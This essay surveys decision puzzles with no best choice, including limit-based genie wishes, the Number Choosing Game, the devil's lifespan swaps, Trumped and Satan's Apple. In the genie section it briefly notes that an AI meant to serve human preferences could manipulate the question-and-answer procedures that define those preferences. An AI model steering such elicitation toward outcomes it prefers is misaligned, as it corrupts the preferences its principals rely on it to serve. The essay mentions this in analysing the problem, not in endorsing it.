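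One of the forum's readers suggested something similar, with backup copies voting on any change that one of them tried out. Suppose a wish for death takes effect only if every member of a panel agrees, and each agrees independently with probability 1/10. A panel of 2 log₁₀ k copies brings the risk on try k down to 1/k². At try 1,000, there are six copies and the risk is one in a million. With half as many copies the risk is 1/k, and death is certain again. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because copies of one man have the same temperament and most of the same memories, so whatever persuades one may well persuade them all. Eubanks (2008) distinguishes two ways to survive indefinitely, being many and being smart, and argues that a single individual has to rely on being smart.

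Someone else asked why the wisher should object to this outcome. If he eventually wished for death after trying so many alternatives, he would know more about them than he does now. That would carry some weight if he had come back to the question many times and always reached the same answer. But he needs to wish for death only once for it to be the final result, while he would have to choose a farm on every try from some point on. The procedure favours any wish that prevents later wishes, such as a wish to become a stone, whatever its merits.

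### Settling on the wrong wish

The sequence can also converge on something the wisher would hate. Suppose he finds after each try that he would have been slightly happier if he had cared a little less about his family, and he adjusts. If each adjustment leaves him caring 99% as much as before, he still cares 90% as much after 10 tries, but only 37% as much after 100 and less than 1% after 500. In the limit he doesn't care about them at all, which would have appalled him at the start, even though he approves of each adjustment as he makes it.

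If the genie reverses each wish, he also reverses any change to the wisher's character that the wish produced directly. But the wisher's character can still change over many tries because he remembers them. After a million tries, almost everything the wisher remembers will have happened in hypothetical lives, and his original life will have little influence on what he wants.

*Values determined by "stopping" properties*, an essay on methods for working out what people value, has a more extreme example, in which a somewhat altruistic being goes through a series of perfectly rational self-improvements and ends up destroying all life. In a related discussion, one reader objected that values can change a lot without becoming bad. He would not want to lose his concern about intense suffering, but he would not mind if some of his other values drifted. The wisher could perhaps tell the genie which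 of his values to hold fixed, but he would then have to list them correctly in advance, which he made the limit-based wish partly to avoid.

### Repairs

For a sequence that has no limit, mathematicians often take the average of the first n terms and let n grow. The averages of 1, −1, 1, −1, … approach 0. The genie can't average a farm and a kingdom, but it could choose between them at random, giving each wish a probability equal to its long-run share of the tries. Each wish in a cycle of three would have a probability of 1/3. That is reasonable for the man who can't decide how to spend his money, but worse for Granny Weatherwax's wisher, who would have a two-thirds chance of getting something he regretted.

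The long-run shares may not exist either. Suppose the wisher wants a farm once, then a kingdom twice, then a farm four times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The farm's share of the tries keeps swinging between about one-third and two-thirds. Averaging also doesn't rule out death as the result. If the wisher dies and the genie counts death as his answer on every later try, death's share approaches 1, because only finitely many tries came before it.

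The genie could instead stop at the first wish that the wisher repeats. If wishes have a maximum length, the wisher is sure to repeat one eventually unless he dies first, and stopping early limits the danger. With a constant risk of one in a thousand, he has a 99.1% chance of surviving ten tries. But in Granny Weatherwax's cycle, the first wish he repeats is the bad one he makes on tries 1 and 4. Requiring the same wish twice in a row would exclude cycles, but a man who lacks the imagination to wish for anything but sausages would be finished after two tries.

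A malicious genie could also exploit a stopping rule by spoiling every hypothetical result until the wisher happened to repeat a wish that suited the genie. *Values determined by “stopping” properties* notes that an AI meant to serve human preferences could easily manipulate some of the procedures that define those preferences, such as a series of questions and answers.

The fix for drift is to keep the wisher close to where he started. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* lists this among several broad ways of making such processes safer. Suppose the genie stops before the wisher's concern for his family falls below 90% of its original level. The genie then stops after 10 tries, because an eleventh would bring that concern down to 89.5%. The threshold now determines the answer, and 90% is arbitrary, but the original wisher can choose the threshold himself before any drift has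 happened.

The proposer suggested that the wisher could protect himself from death by adding to each hypothetical wish that the genie must not grant it if it would make him want to die, or kill him before he could consider the question. He has to include this clause every time, so the calculation above now applies to the chance that he forgets it. It would be safer for the real wisher to include a safeguard once, in the outer wish, telling the genie to refuse any hypothetical wish that would leave the hypothetical wisher unable to make another. This would rule out death and becoming a stone, but not a wish to be permanently content with sausages, after which he could still make other wishes but never would.

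### The discarded wishers

To find out what the wisher would ask for, the genie may have to create copies of him again and again. One reader objected that this means creating and destroying at least BB(G) copies. If a single copy went through all the tries, there would be only one to destroy, but it would have lived through BB(G) outcomes, many of them presumably awful.

The genie may be able to take a shortcut. Dos Santos and colleagues built an AI system that searches for rules summarizing many steps of a Turing machine at once, as the rule for Antihydra does. Similarly, a genie who noticed that the fourth wisher was identical to the first would need to run only three tries. He could work out any later try from the remainder when its number is divided by three. He could not do this if the wisher kept changing unpredictably.

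A simulated wisher might not be conscious, or might not matter morally even if he were, but this doubt does little to weaken the objection. Even if there were only one chance in G that the copies mattered, the expected number that mattered would be BB(G)/G, still far more than G. Someone who reasons by expected numbers can ignore the objection only if he is certain that the copies don't matter, or if he disregards such small probabilities.

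The proposer would have the genie give every simulated copy "a bliss-universe." If the copies count, their happiness would matter incomparably more than anything that happened to the original wisher. He might as well wish for the blissful copies directly and leave out the limit.

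## The wish for the longest life or the largest number

A wisher who asks directly for something good still has to say how much of it he wants. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) consider an offer from God to let you live for any finite number of years you choose, but not forever.

There is no best answer, as with the genie's endless series of improving options. If a longer life is always better, then for any number of years n, n + 1 is better, and it is also finite and so allowed. A genie could not grant "the longest finite life" either, because no possible life fits that description.

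How much this matters depends on how the utility of a life grows with its length. Utility may be bounded, as when a life of n years is worth 1 − 1/n and the supremum is 1, or unbounded, as when it is worth n.

| Years named | Utility if bounded (1 − 1/n) | What a longer life could add | Utility if unbounded (n) | What a longer life could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | less than 0.1 | 10 | any amount |
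| 1,000 | 0.999 | less than 0.001 | 1,000 | any amount |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | less than 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | any amount |

If utility is bounded, someone who asks for 1,000 years could have done better, but only very slightly. If utility is unbounded, it has no maximum, so someone who asks for a million years is no closer to one than someone who asks for ten.

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that the question of which lifespan you should choose has no answer in either case. For bounded utility, they offer a vague guideline to pick a large number. How large depends on the wisher. If the utility of n years were n/(n + 100), a hundred years would take the wisher only halfway to the supremum of 1, and reaching 0.999 would take 99,900 years. For utility that grows in proportion to the length of life, they think even this guideline is unavailable unless someone stipulates an arbitrary threshold.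 That leaves only a ranking in which asking for one year is better than asking for none, two is better than one, and so on.

They also ask what would cause a person to name one lifespan rather than another. They don't see this as much of a problem, since a donkey between two equally attractive bales of hay will go to one of them rather than starve. But the donkey has nothing to regret, because the bales are equally good, while the wisher could always have lived longer by naming a longer lifespan.

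### Three games with no best move

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, have made several games out of this problem. In the Doubling Box, from 2012, an immortal person owns a sealed box that holds one unit of utility. The contents double every day until she opens it. After ten days the box holds 1,024 units and after eleven it holds 2,048, so she always does better by waiting one more day. But the limit of the plans "open it on day 1", "open it on day 2" and so on is never to open it, which is the worst plan because she gets nothing.

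A reader of *The Number Choosing Game*, a 2016 post on the same forum, defended waiting forever in a similar case. He argued that in a world that never ends, there is never a moment at which the person who waits has lost. Another reader replied that continuing is an improvement only if you eventually stop.

Armstrong (2013) gives a more useful reply in *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, pointing out that nobody really has infinitely many plans to choose from. Someone who thinks for an hour can consider only finitely many, such as "stop on day 1,000" or "think for another hour". She can estimate what each would bring her, given how well she keeps her resolutions, and one of them will be best. Armstrong advises estimating the largest number you can compute and store, and waiting that many days. This approach helps people, though those who are better at finding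 plans will do far better than others. A god can consider every plan and so still has no best one.

In the Number Choosing Game, you name any finite number x and receive x units of utility. The rules compensate you for any time or effort you spend naming it. A player who names x + 1 is more rational than an otherwise identical player who names x, so for every player there is a more rational one. The post defines perfect rationality as the ability to maximise utility and concludes that no player could be perfectly rational.

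The best reply is to accept the reasoning but reject the definition. One reader said that we can call one choice more rational than another even when no choice is the most rational. Another compared the game to linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. A program that returns "this problem is unbounded" has made no mistake. On this view, the game shows only that some problems have no solution, and failing to solve them is no defect. The post's author replied that a perfectly rational player can recognise this but must still name a number. That is true, but it supports Arntzenius and colleagues' ranking as much as the claim that rationality has failed.

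The trouble can arise even when the utility on offer is limited. In *Higher than the most high*, also from 2013, Armstrong describes a contest for one unit of utility. You and a Mrs X each privately name an integer to an all-powerful being. Whoever names the higher one gets the unit, and the other gets nothing. A player who never answers loses to one who does.

Choosing a number at random does not help. Suppose you knew Mrs X's probability of naming each integer. These probabilities add up to 1, so there is some number N that she exceeds less than 0.1% of the time. You could name N + 1 and win more than 99.9% of the time. She could do the same to you if she knew your probabilities. You can't both win that often, so whatever strategies the two of you use, at least one of you could do better by switching.

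The mathematician Abraham Wald described essentially the same game in 1945. In *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026), Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe show that it does have stable pairs of strategies if the players may use a stranger kind of probability, which gives each single integer a probability of zero but all the integers together a probability of 1. If you fix your own integer first, Mrs X's is certain to be higher, and vice versa. As *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies* (2011) notes, the value of the game therefore depends on the order of the calculation, although the rules treat the players alike. That paper proposes a theory on which the game is fair. Khan and colleagues instead look at versions with large but finite sets of integers, and find that the result can be a tie or a win for either player. They interpret these as cases in which the players are equally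 good at naming large integers or one of them is better. If so, the rules alone do not determine who should win.

A reader suggested that Armstrong's contest accept only computer programs that print the number and then stop. If the length of the program is also limited, there are finitely many possible entries, so one of them prints the largest number. This is probably the strongest reply, because it gives the contest a best entry. But no algorithm can find that entry for every limit, for the same reason that none can compute the busy beaver function.

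### A random answer

Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, noticed that when utility is unbounded, a player can choose at random in a way that has infinite expected utility. For example, toss a coin until it lands tails. If that happens on toss k, name 2ᵏ. The probability of this is 1/2ᵏ, so the expected value is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows without bound. It therefore exceeds the value of any number the player could name directly. This is the well-known St Petersburg gamble, and it may look like the best possible answer.

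But the player could toss the coin in the same way and name 2ᵏ + 1, which would leave him one unit better off whichever way the coin falls. Armstrong made this objection and concluded that choosing among random procedures is the same problem as choosing among numbers. Expected utility does not distinguish the two procedures, because it is infinite for both.

The player will also want to go back on his answer. Half the time the first toss lands tails and he has to name 2, and his chance of naming a number above 1,000 is only 1 in 512. Any number he gets is finite, so he would rather start again than name it, and the same will be true of the next number. He can use the procedure only if something makes him accept the result.

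With bounded utility, the gamble is simply a bad idea. If naming n brings 1 − 1/n, the expected utility is

1 − (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

which is exactly what he would get by naming 3. Nor does infinite expectation help against Mrs X. If she names 1,000, the coin-tosser beats her once in 512 contests. Armstrong devised the contest partly to show this.

A broader objection came up in the discussion of Armstrong's earlier post. If there is any chance that a powerful being will one day give you a random amount of utility drawn in this way, your expected utility is already infinite, and nothing you do can raise it. Armstrong replied that we should care about the effect of our own actions and not about gifts that may arrive regardless. Acting on that reply requires comparing options by the difference between them, since their totals are all infinite.

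### Where to stop

Instead of looking for the best answer, a player can accept any that is good enough, which economists call satisficing. This works well if utility is bounded. In Armstrong's example of a bounded game, the player names any real number r above zero and receives 1 − r. This game has no best answer either, but one reader was happy to answer with 1 divided by the busy beaver value of Graham's number and "move on with my life". Another suggested choosing a tiny amount of utility and never giving up more than that.

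Any particular threshold is much harder to defend when utility is unbounded. *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, the sequel to the Number Choosing Game, argues that no objective standard exists for a "reasonably large" number. If a rational player may stop anywhere, he may stop at 1. Suppose he starts a million units below zero, in a horrible condition that the first million units from the game would reverse. If he says "1", he stays in that condition when he could have escaped it without giving anything up.

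In another version, the number named is the amount of suffering the game will relieve. The player names an enormous number, and the gamemaster takes him to a planet whose people are being tortured and tells him that a slightly longer number would have saved them. Nobody can blame him for not naming the largest number. It is less clear that he has an excuse for not saving these people, which he could have done at no loss to himself. One of Armstrong's readers proposed a similar excuse for God, who could always have made a better world than ours and so had to stop somewhere. But this would excuse God for making a world of any quality.

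A fixed threshold also leads to odd behaviour. A player who always names the same number, X, will refuse to pay more than X for a turn, even though he could recover any price by naming a larger number. He might decide instead to name X plus whatever he paid. A trader could then buy the turn from him for slightly more than the number he was about to name, sell it back to him for nearly a billion more, and repeat this as often as she liked, because each time he could plan to name a larger number and so would never object.

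One could avoid these difficulties by requiring rational people to have bounded utility. Arntzenius and colleagues would rather not. They imagine a Methuselah who says that for any probability p above zero, however small, there is some number of extra years n such that he prefers a chance p of getting them to a dollar for certain. In terms of utility, this means

p × U(n years) > U($1), so U(n years) > U($1)/p

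As p shrinks, the right-hand side grows without bound, so his utility for years of life must be unbounded. Arntzenius and colleagues see nothing incoherent in his preferences and want a decision theory that allows them.

If writing a longer number lowers the wisher's utility, there can be a best answer where there was none before. Suppose his utility is 1 − 1/n, and he writes a 1 followed by as many zeros as he likes, but each zero subtracts 0.001. Two zeros leave him with 0.99 − 0.002 = 0.988, three with 0.999 − 0.003 = 0.996, and four with 0.9999 − 0.004 = 0.9959. He should stop at three and live for 1,000 years. If his utility is n, however, each zero multiplies it by ten and still subtracts only 0.001, so he should keep writing until something else stops him. "The Number Choosing Game" accepts that there is a best answer in our universe, because a player has to balance the gain from a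 longer number against the risk of dying before he finishes it. Such drawbacks are deliberately left out of the game to test whether logic alone guarantees a best choice.

The ranking that Arntzenius and colleagues fall back on is easier to defend than any of these repairs, but it gives the wisher less guidance. It rules out asking for zero years but does not settle how many years are enough. One reader of the Number Choosing Game proposed letting players answer with an endless list of better and better choices. A list would be optimal if, for every possible choice, it contained something at least as good. By this test, both 1, 2, 3, … and 1, 10, 100, … are optimal. This is a sensible description of what it would mean to solve the problem, but a genie can give each person only one lifespan.

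### The devil's swaps

So far the wisher has been certain to receive whatever he names. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a case where he must accept a little risk to get extra years. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by 0.1%.

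| Swaps accepted | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every swap looks like a good one, since it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. (The Number Choosing Game post has a quicker way to ruin, in which each toss of a coin triples your utility or destroys it. Each toss raises your expected utility by half, and after ten tosses your chance of having anything left is 1 in 1,024.)

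Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of the value of risky prospects must be timid, be reckless, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They are not drawn to the last option and set it aside. Under a timid theory, there are cases where no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Under a reckless theory, for any sure payoff and any probability, however tiny, there is some larger payoff worth gambling on at that probability. For someone who maximises expected utility, timidity amounts to bounded utility for good things, and recklessness to unbounded utility.

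Suppose the utility of n years is 1 − 1/n again. After three swaps, your ticket has an expected utility of 0.999³ × 0.999, or 0.999⁴. A fourth swap would lower the chance of success to 0.999⁴. Since every finite life has a utility below 1, the new ticket would be worth less than 0.999⁴, even if the devil offered 10¹⁰⁰ years instead of 10,000. So your best choice is to stop at three swaps, whereas God's original offer had no best choice. But stopping there means turning down any number of years to avoid an extra risk of 0.1%.

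The same caution looks worse when the probabilities are ordinary. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is very close to the upper bound, and you choose between two prospects that depend on a fair coin. The first gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. With bounded utility, you may have to prefer the first, giving up a 50% chance of 10⁷⁰ times as many happy years to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

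Another of their arguments concerns a machine that has a 10% chance of being switched on and would then save 1,000 lives. A second machine would save 10,000, but 1% of the time it would malfunction and save only 999. A third would save 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctioned. Each machine seems better than the one before. The thousandth replacement would save 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, or none if it malfunctioned, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. A timid theory can imply that no number of lives would compensate for a fall of that size, and anyone who accepts this must say which of the thousand replacements was a mistake. Bounded value also makes the importance of helping people depend on how well things are going elsewhere. If many good lives in remote galaxies had already brought the universe close to the bound, greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives on Earth would add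 almost no value.

With unbounded utility you accept all 50,000 swaps, and if the devil has more to offer, there is again no best place to stop. Any reckless theory, not only expected utility, leads to gambles like the St Petersburg gamble. It lets us choose payoffs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each so large that a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ is better than the previous payoff for certain. A gamble that offers each xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ is then better than every one of its possible results. Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinity. For any finite lifespan and any probability, however small, that chance of some longer finite life is better than the lifespan for certain, and living for ever is better still. A reckless person should therefore prefer a 1 in 10²¹ chance of an infinite life to any finite life that God offers.

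Beckstead and Thomas suggest that our intuitions about such huge payoffs may be unreliable, which would make recklessness easier to accept. They think bounds are especially implausible for bad things, because each additional year of misery does not seem to matter less than the one before.

*A response to Puzzles for Everyone*, written against the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's claim that every moral theory faces such problems, proposes leaving the swaps to chance. Before each one, you draw a ball from an urn. If it is black you accept the swap, and if not you stop for good. Suppose 90% of the balls are black. You will accept nine swaps on average, and your overall chance of holding a ticket that works is

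0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.999) ≈ 0.991

The expected number of years is infinite, although you have a one in ten chance of stopping immediately with only the year you already had. This procedure can look inconsistent, because you may accept one swap and then refuse the next, even though the next is no worse. A defender can reply that you don't have to treat each act as expressing an attitude to expected payoffs, and that the procedure as a whole balances risk and reward acceptably.

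This is quite a reasonable policy for the deathbed. But somebody has to choose the proportion of black balls, and the argument for 90% over 91% is no clearer than the argument for nine swaps over ten. Chappell objected that the proposal doesn't answer the decision theorists' question of which gambles are worth taking. He would probably accept some exact number of swaps, N, himself, and he admits he is puzzled about how to justify not going on to N + 1.

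## Deals that are each worth taking and together ruinous

Each of the devil's deathbed swaps carried a small risk, and the risks added up, but a series of deals can also ruin someone who runs no risk. In "Trumped", a puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory and God offers him a deal. If he spends tomorrow in Hell, he can spend the next two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, as he is leaving Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven in return for one more day in Hell. He accepts this and every later offer for the same reason, so he stays in Hell forever.

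In the table, a day in Heaven is worth +1, a day in Hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0, and God makes no more offers once Donald refuses one.

| Deals accepted | In Hell | In Heaven | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never | 0 |
| 1 | day 1 | days 2–3 | +1 |
| 2 | days 1–2 | days 3–6 | +2 |
| 3 | days 1–3 | days 4–9 | +3 |
| 10 | days 1–10 | days 11–30 | +10 |
| all | every day | never | falls without bound |

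Accepting one more deal improves any plan that stops after finitely many deals, but the limit of these improving plans is the worst plan of all. Donald spends day 5, for example, in Purgatory if he accepts at most one deal, in Heaven if he accepts two, three or four, and in Hell if he accepts five or more. He likewise spends any other given day in Hell once he accepts enough deals, and accepting more doesn't change that. Day by day, the plans therefore approach an eternity in Hell, even though their total value grows without bound.

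The trouble arises only because the offers never run out. If God made just ten, Donald should accept them all and have his 20 days in Heaven.

The puzzle is adapted from a 1997 paper by Arntzenius and McCarthy, and it has two older forerunners. In John Pollock's puzzle (1983), an immortal person owns a bottle of EverBetter wine, which improves for ever, so it is always better to wait before drinking it. This is like the Doubling Box, since someone who always waits never tastes the wine. In Edward Gracely's "Devil's offer" (1988), waiting is also painful. A woman in Hell may play a game once, on any day she chooses. If she wins, she goes to Heaven for ever, and if she loses, she stays in Hell for ever. Her chance of winning is 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third, and so on. By day 100 it is 99%, and waiting another day raises it by only about 1 in 10,000. But if eternity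 in Heaven is infinitely valuable, even that increase is worth another day in Hell, so she waits for ever.

"Rouble trouble" applies the same structure to money. Donald pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars for an endless series of offers between 12:00 and 1:00. At 12:00 the bank gives him roubles numbered 1 to 10, on condition that he burns number 1. At 12:30 it gives him numbers 11 to 20 and he burns number 2, at 12:45 it gives him 21 to 30 and he burns number 3, and so on. After n offers he has 9n roubles. At 1:00 he has none, because he burned rouble n at the nth offer, whatever n is.

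His running total does not determine this result. If he instead burned the highest-numbered rouble each time (10, 20, 30 and so on), he would still have 9n roubles after n offers, but at 1:00 he would have infinitely many.

Arntzenius and colleagues think Donald makes a simple mistake in both puzzles by judging each offer without asking which later offers he will accept. If he will accept infinitely many of the bank's later offers, he will end up with nothing whether or not he accepts the first. They then construct a harder puzzle, in which taking the later choices into account doesn't help.

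### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden, though she may still eat the pieces. She wants above all to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) assigns numbers to the case. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Each piece Eve eats gives her utility equal to its fraction of the apple, and being expelled lowers her utility by 10. Satan advises her to consider piece 1 by itself.

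| What else Eve takes | Utility if she takes piece 1 | Utility if she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pieces 2 and 3 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Every other piece | −9 | −9.5 |

Whatever other pieces Eve takes, she does better by taking piece 1 than by refusing it, so taking it is the dominant option. If she takes infinitely many other pieces, she will have to leave anyway and might as well have more apple. The same holds for every other piece. But if she follows Satan's advice for every piece, she takes them all and gets −9, instead of the 0 she would get by taking none.

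This kind of reasoning is sound when there are finitely many options. Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of choosing an outfit for a party. Suppose your green trousers go better than any of your others with every combination of shoes, socks and so on. Because you have finitely many outfits, at least one is best. Any outfit without the green trousers would be better with them, so a best outfit must include them.

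The proof works only if there is a best outfit, and Eve has no best plan. Taking the first n pieces gives her 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and she could always do better by taking one more. Taking infinitely many is worse than taking none. We therefore cannot argue that the best plan must include piece 1. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality does not always require a person to choose dominant options when there are infinitely many choices.

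The puzzle also depends on the fact that no single piece makes the difference between staying and leaving. Suppose Satan's rule were that Eve must leave if she takes 100 pieces or more. Then taking piece 1 would not be dominant, because if she took exactly 99 others, it would be the hundredth and would get her expelled. Under the actual rule, adding or removing one piece never changes whether the total is finite or infinite, so there is no particular piece she could refuse to avoid expulsion.

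So if Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, the puzzle is fairly easy. She should reject Satan's argument and take some large finite number. The first ten pieces already give her 0.999.

### One piece at a time

Now suppose Satan offers the pieces one after another, ever faster, so that Eve has answered every offer within two minutes. What she should do depends on whether she can bind herself, that is, fix her future choices so that she cannot revise them. If she can, she is in much the same position as when she chooses all at once. She can bind herself to taking only the first million pieces and remain in the Garden.

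If she can't, the right choice depends on how she thinks each choice will affect the later ones. If she is confident that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. If she is instead sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, she should treat those as fixed and take the piece, which is better by 1/2 whatever they are. The same is true at every later piece. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if Eve always believes this, she is rationally required to take every piece and so be expelled.

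A plan she is free to abandon does not help. If she resolves to stop after a million pieces and Satan offers her another, taking it still gives her slightly more apple and has no effect on what she does later, so she has a reason to break her resolution.

Even binding has to be extremely reliable. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that if Eve has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of accidentally taking each later piece, she is certain to take infinitely many. To be safe, her chances of a slip must add up to a finite total, like the risks of death in the limit-based wish.

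Arntzenius and colleagues try to make Eve's ruin seem less paradoxical by imagining infinitely many advisors deciding for her. Each sits in a separate cubicle, cares only about Eve's interests, and decides about one piece at the same time as all the others. Advisor 37 cannot affect what the others decide, so he should tell her to take piece 37. Together the advisors get Eve expelled, but it is hard to say which of them made a mistake.

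They conclude that circumstances can punish a rational person "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". People already knew that binding could help someone like Ulysses, who expected the Sirens to distort his desires. Eve needs it even though her desires never change and she reasons correctly throughout.

### Judging the whole series

Arntzenius and colleagues reject the view that Eve's series of choices is irrational even though each choice is rational. They argue that people make individual decisions at particular times. A rule that condemned only the whole series would give Eve no reason to refuse any particular piece.

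Arntzenius and colleagues consider a case where the reply is more tempting. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. He always says "0" and gets nothing. They think whether he decided irrationally depends on whether he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1". If he could have, and this would have made him more likely to win, then failing to do so was an irrational decision. If he could not, he made no irrational decision.

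Following a rule about the whole series seems more reasonable for Fred than for Eve. He gives up nothing by saying "1", so he could follow the rule without ever acting against his interests. Eve would have to refuse pieces that she would be better off taking, given what she will do later.

Meacham has a different objection. He thinks Arntzenius and colleagues rely on what he calls the Binding Principle, the claim that if a theory of decision gives bad results only for people who cannot bind themselves, those results do not count against the theory. He rejects it because giving Eve the power to bind herself gives her more options and so changes the problem. Even if she would have been all right in some other situation, the theory's advice is no better in this one. He points out that omniscience would be useful too, but we do not excuse a theory's bad advice because an omniscient person would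 not have needed it.

The principle would also excuse a theory in cases with only finitely many choices. In one of Meacham's examples, a man stands in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. Death has already written down which city to meet him in, based on a very reliable prediction. Each city is an hour's walk away, and in five hours it will be dark and jackals will eat anyone still outside. As the man walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death expects him there, so he turns back towards Damascus, and the same thing happens on the way. Causal decision theory, which compares options by what they would bring about, tells him to keep turning round. He wanders for four hours, hungry and thirsty, and then goes to the nearer city. If he could have bound himself, he would have gone straight to one of them. It seems odd to blame only his inability to bind himself, when anyone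 could have advised him to pick a city and keep walking.

Meacham accepts that a theory cannot be blamed for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But he describes a theory, cohesive decision theory, that can avoid Eve's bad result without it. Under this theory, a person should at each choice follow a plan they would have wanted to bind themselves to at the start. The theory evaluates whole plans but still guides the choice about each piece, so it avoids the objection that Arntzenius and colleagues raise to rules about whole series.

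However, cohesive decision theory only *permits* Eve to stop. There is no best plan, so any plan that is good enough is acceptable. Stopping after ten pieces may be good enough, but so may stopping after eleven or twelve. If Eve switches to the next plan each time she is due to stop, she can go on taking pieces for ever without doing anything the theory forbids. Meacham notes that theories proposed by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen are stricter, because under certain conditions they require people to carry out a plan they have already adopted. If Eve has committed herself to ten pieces, she must then refuse the eleventh, even though she would rather have it. This seems the more promising way to keep her in the Garden, but its defenders have to explain why a past decision should outweigh a present gain, which in Eve's case is less than a thousandth of an apple.

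### What a refusal suggests

Evidential decision theory recommends the option that a person would be happiest to learn they had chosen. This may give Eve a reason to refuse a piece even if she cannot bind herself. If advisor 37 thinks that the other advisors reason as he does, refusing piece 37 should make him more confident that they will refuse their pieces too. Arntzenius and colleagues acknowledge that an evidential decision theorist would count this in favour of refusing, but they do not count it themselves, because advisor 37's refusal would not cause anyone else to refuse. Gaifman's principle of acyclicity also excludes this reasoning, since the advisor would be treating his own choice as evidence while making it.

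On Meacham's numbers, the evidence need not be strong. When Eve reaches piece n, that piece and all the later ones together are worth 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Refusing it therefore costs her at most that much, even if it means she will refuse everything else. Expulsion costs 10, so refusing is worthwhile if it lowers her probability of expulsion by more than

1/(10 × 2ⁿ⁻¹)

This is 0.1 for piece 1 and about 0.0002 for piece 10. By the tenth piece, Eve needs only a very slight suspicion that taking it is a sign she will never stop to have reason to refuse it.

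Evidential decision theory can stop Eve from taking every piece only if she suspects that her choices are evidence about one another. Meacham rules this out by stipulating that she regards each choice as evidentially and causally independent of the others. Evidential decision theory then gives the same advice as causal decision theory, and she takes every piece. It is odd for her to believe the choices are independent, since they are so similar and the same person makes them all. In a more natural version of the case, evidential decision theory probably does keep her in the Garden.

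It can also lead to a ruinous series of bets, though. Meacham repeats an example that Arntzenius published in 2008, about ten baseball games in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox each time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, so its expected value is 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70. A bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1, so its expected value is −$0.70. But before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

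Suppose you bet on ten games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Red Sox win one game in ten on average. A bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1, while a bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2. Before each bet, a predictor who is always right tells you whether you will win it. Either way, the Red Sox bet looks $1 better, so evidential decision theory recommends it every time, and you can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. Causal decision theory ignores the prediction, because your bet does not affect who wins. It recommends the Yankees, and you can expect to make $7. However, neither theory protects people from every series of individually reasonable choices that leaves them worse off.

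### Jumps at infinity

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, trace such puzzles to "discontinuity at infinity", where an infinite series of choices that each seem reasonable leads to a result much worse than the limit of the results along the way. Eve's utility approaches 1 as she takes more pieces, but it is −9 if she takes them all.

Gambles can produce the same jump. In a puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues adapt from Vann McGee, a stranger, Ivan, will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers Bill Gates a series of bets on when that will be. Bet 1 pays $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1, and loses $1 if tails never comes, which has a probability of zero. Bet 2 loses $4 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and pays $9 if it comes on toss 2. Bet 3 loses $10 if it comes on toss 2 and pays $21 if it comes on toss 3, and so on. Each bet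 has a positive expected value (bet 2, for example, is worth −$4 × 1/2 + $9 × 1/4 = $0.25), so Bill takes them all.

| First tails on toss | Bill wins | Bill loses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 on bet 1 | $4 on bet 2 | −$1 |
| 2 | $9 on bet 2 | $10 on bet 3 | −$1 |
| 3 | $21 on bet 3 | $22 on bet 4 | −$1 |
| 4 | $45 on bet 4 | $46 on bet 5 | −$1 |

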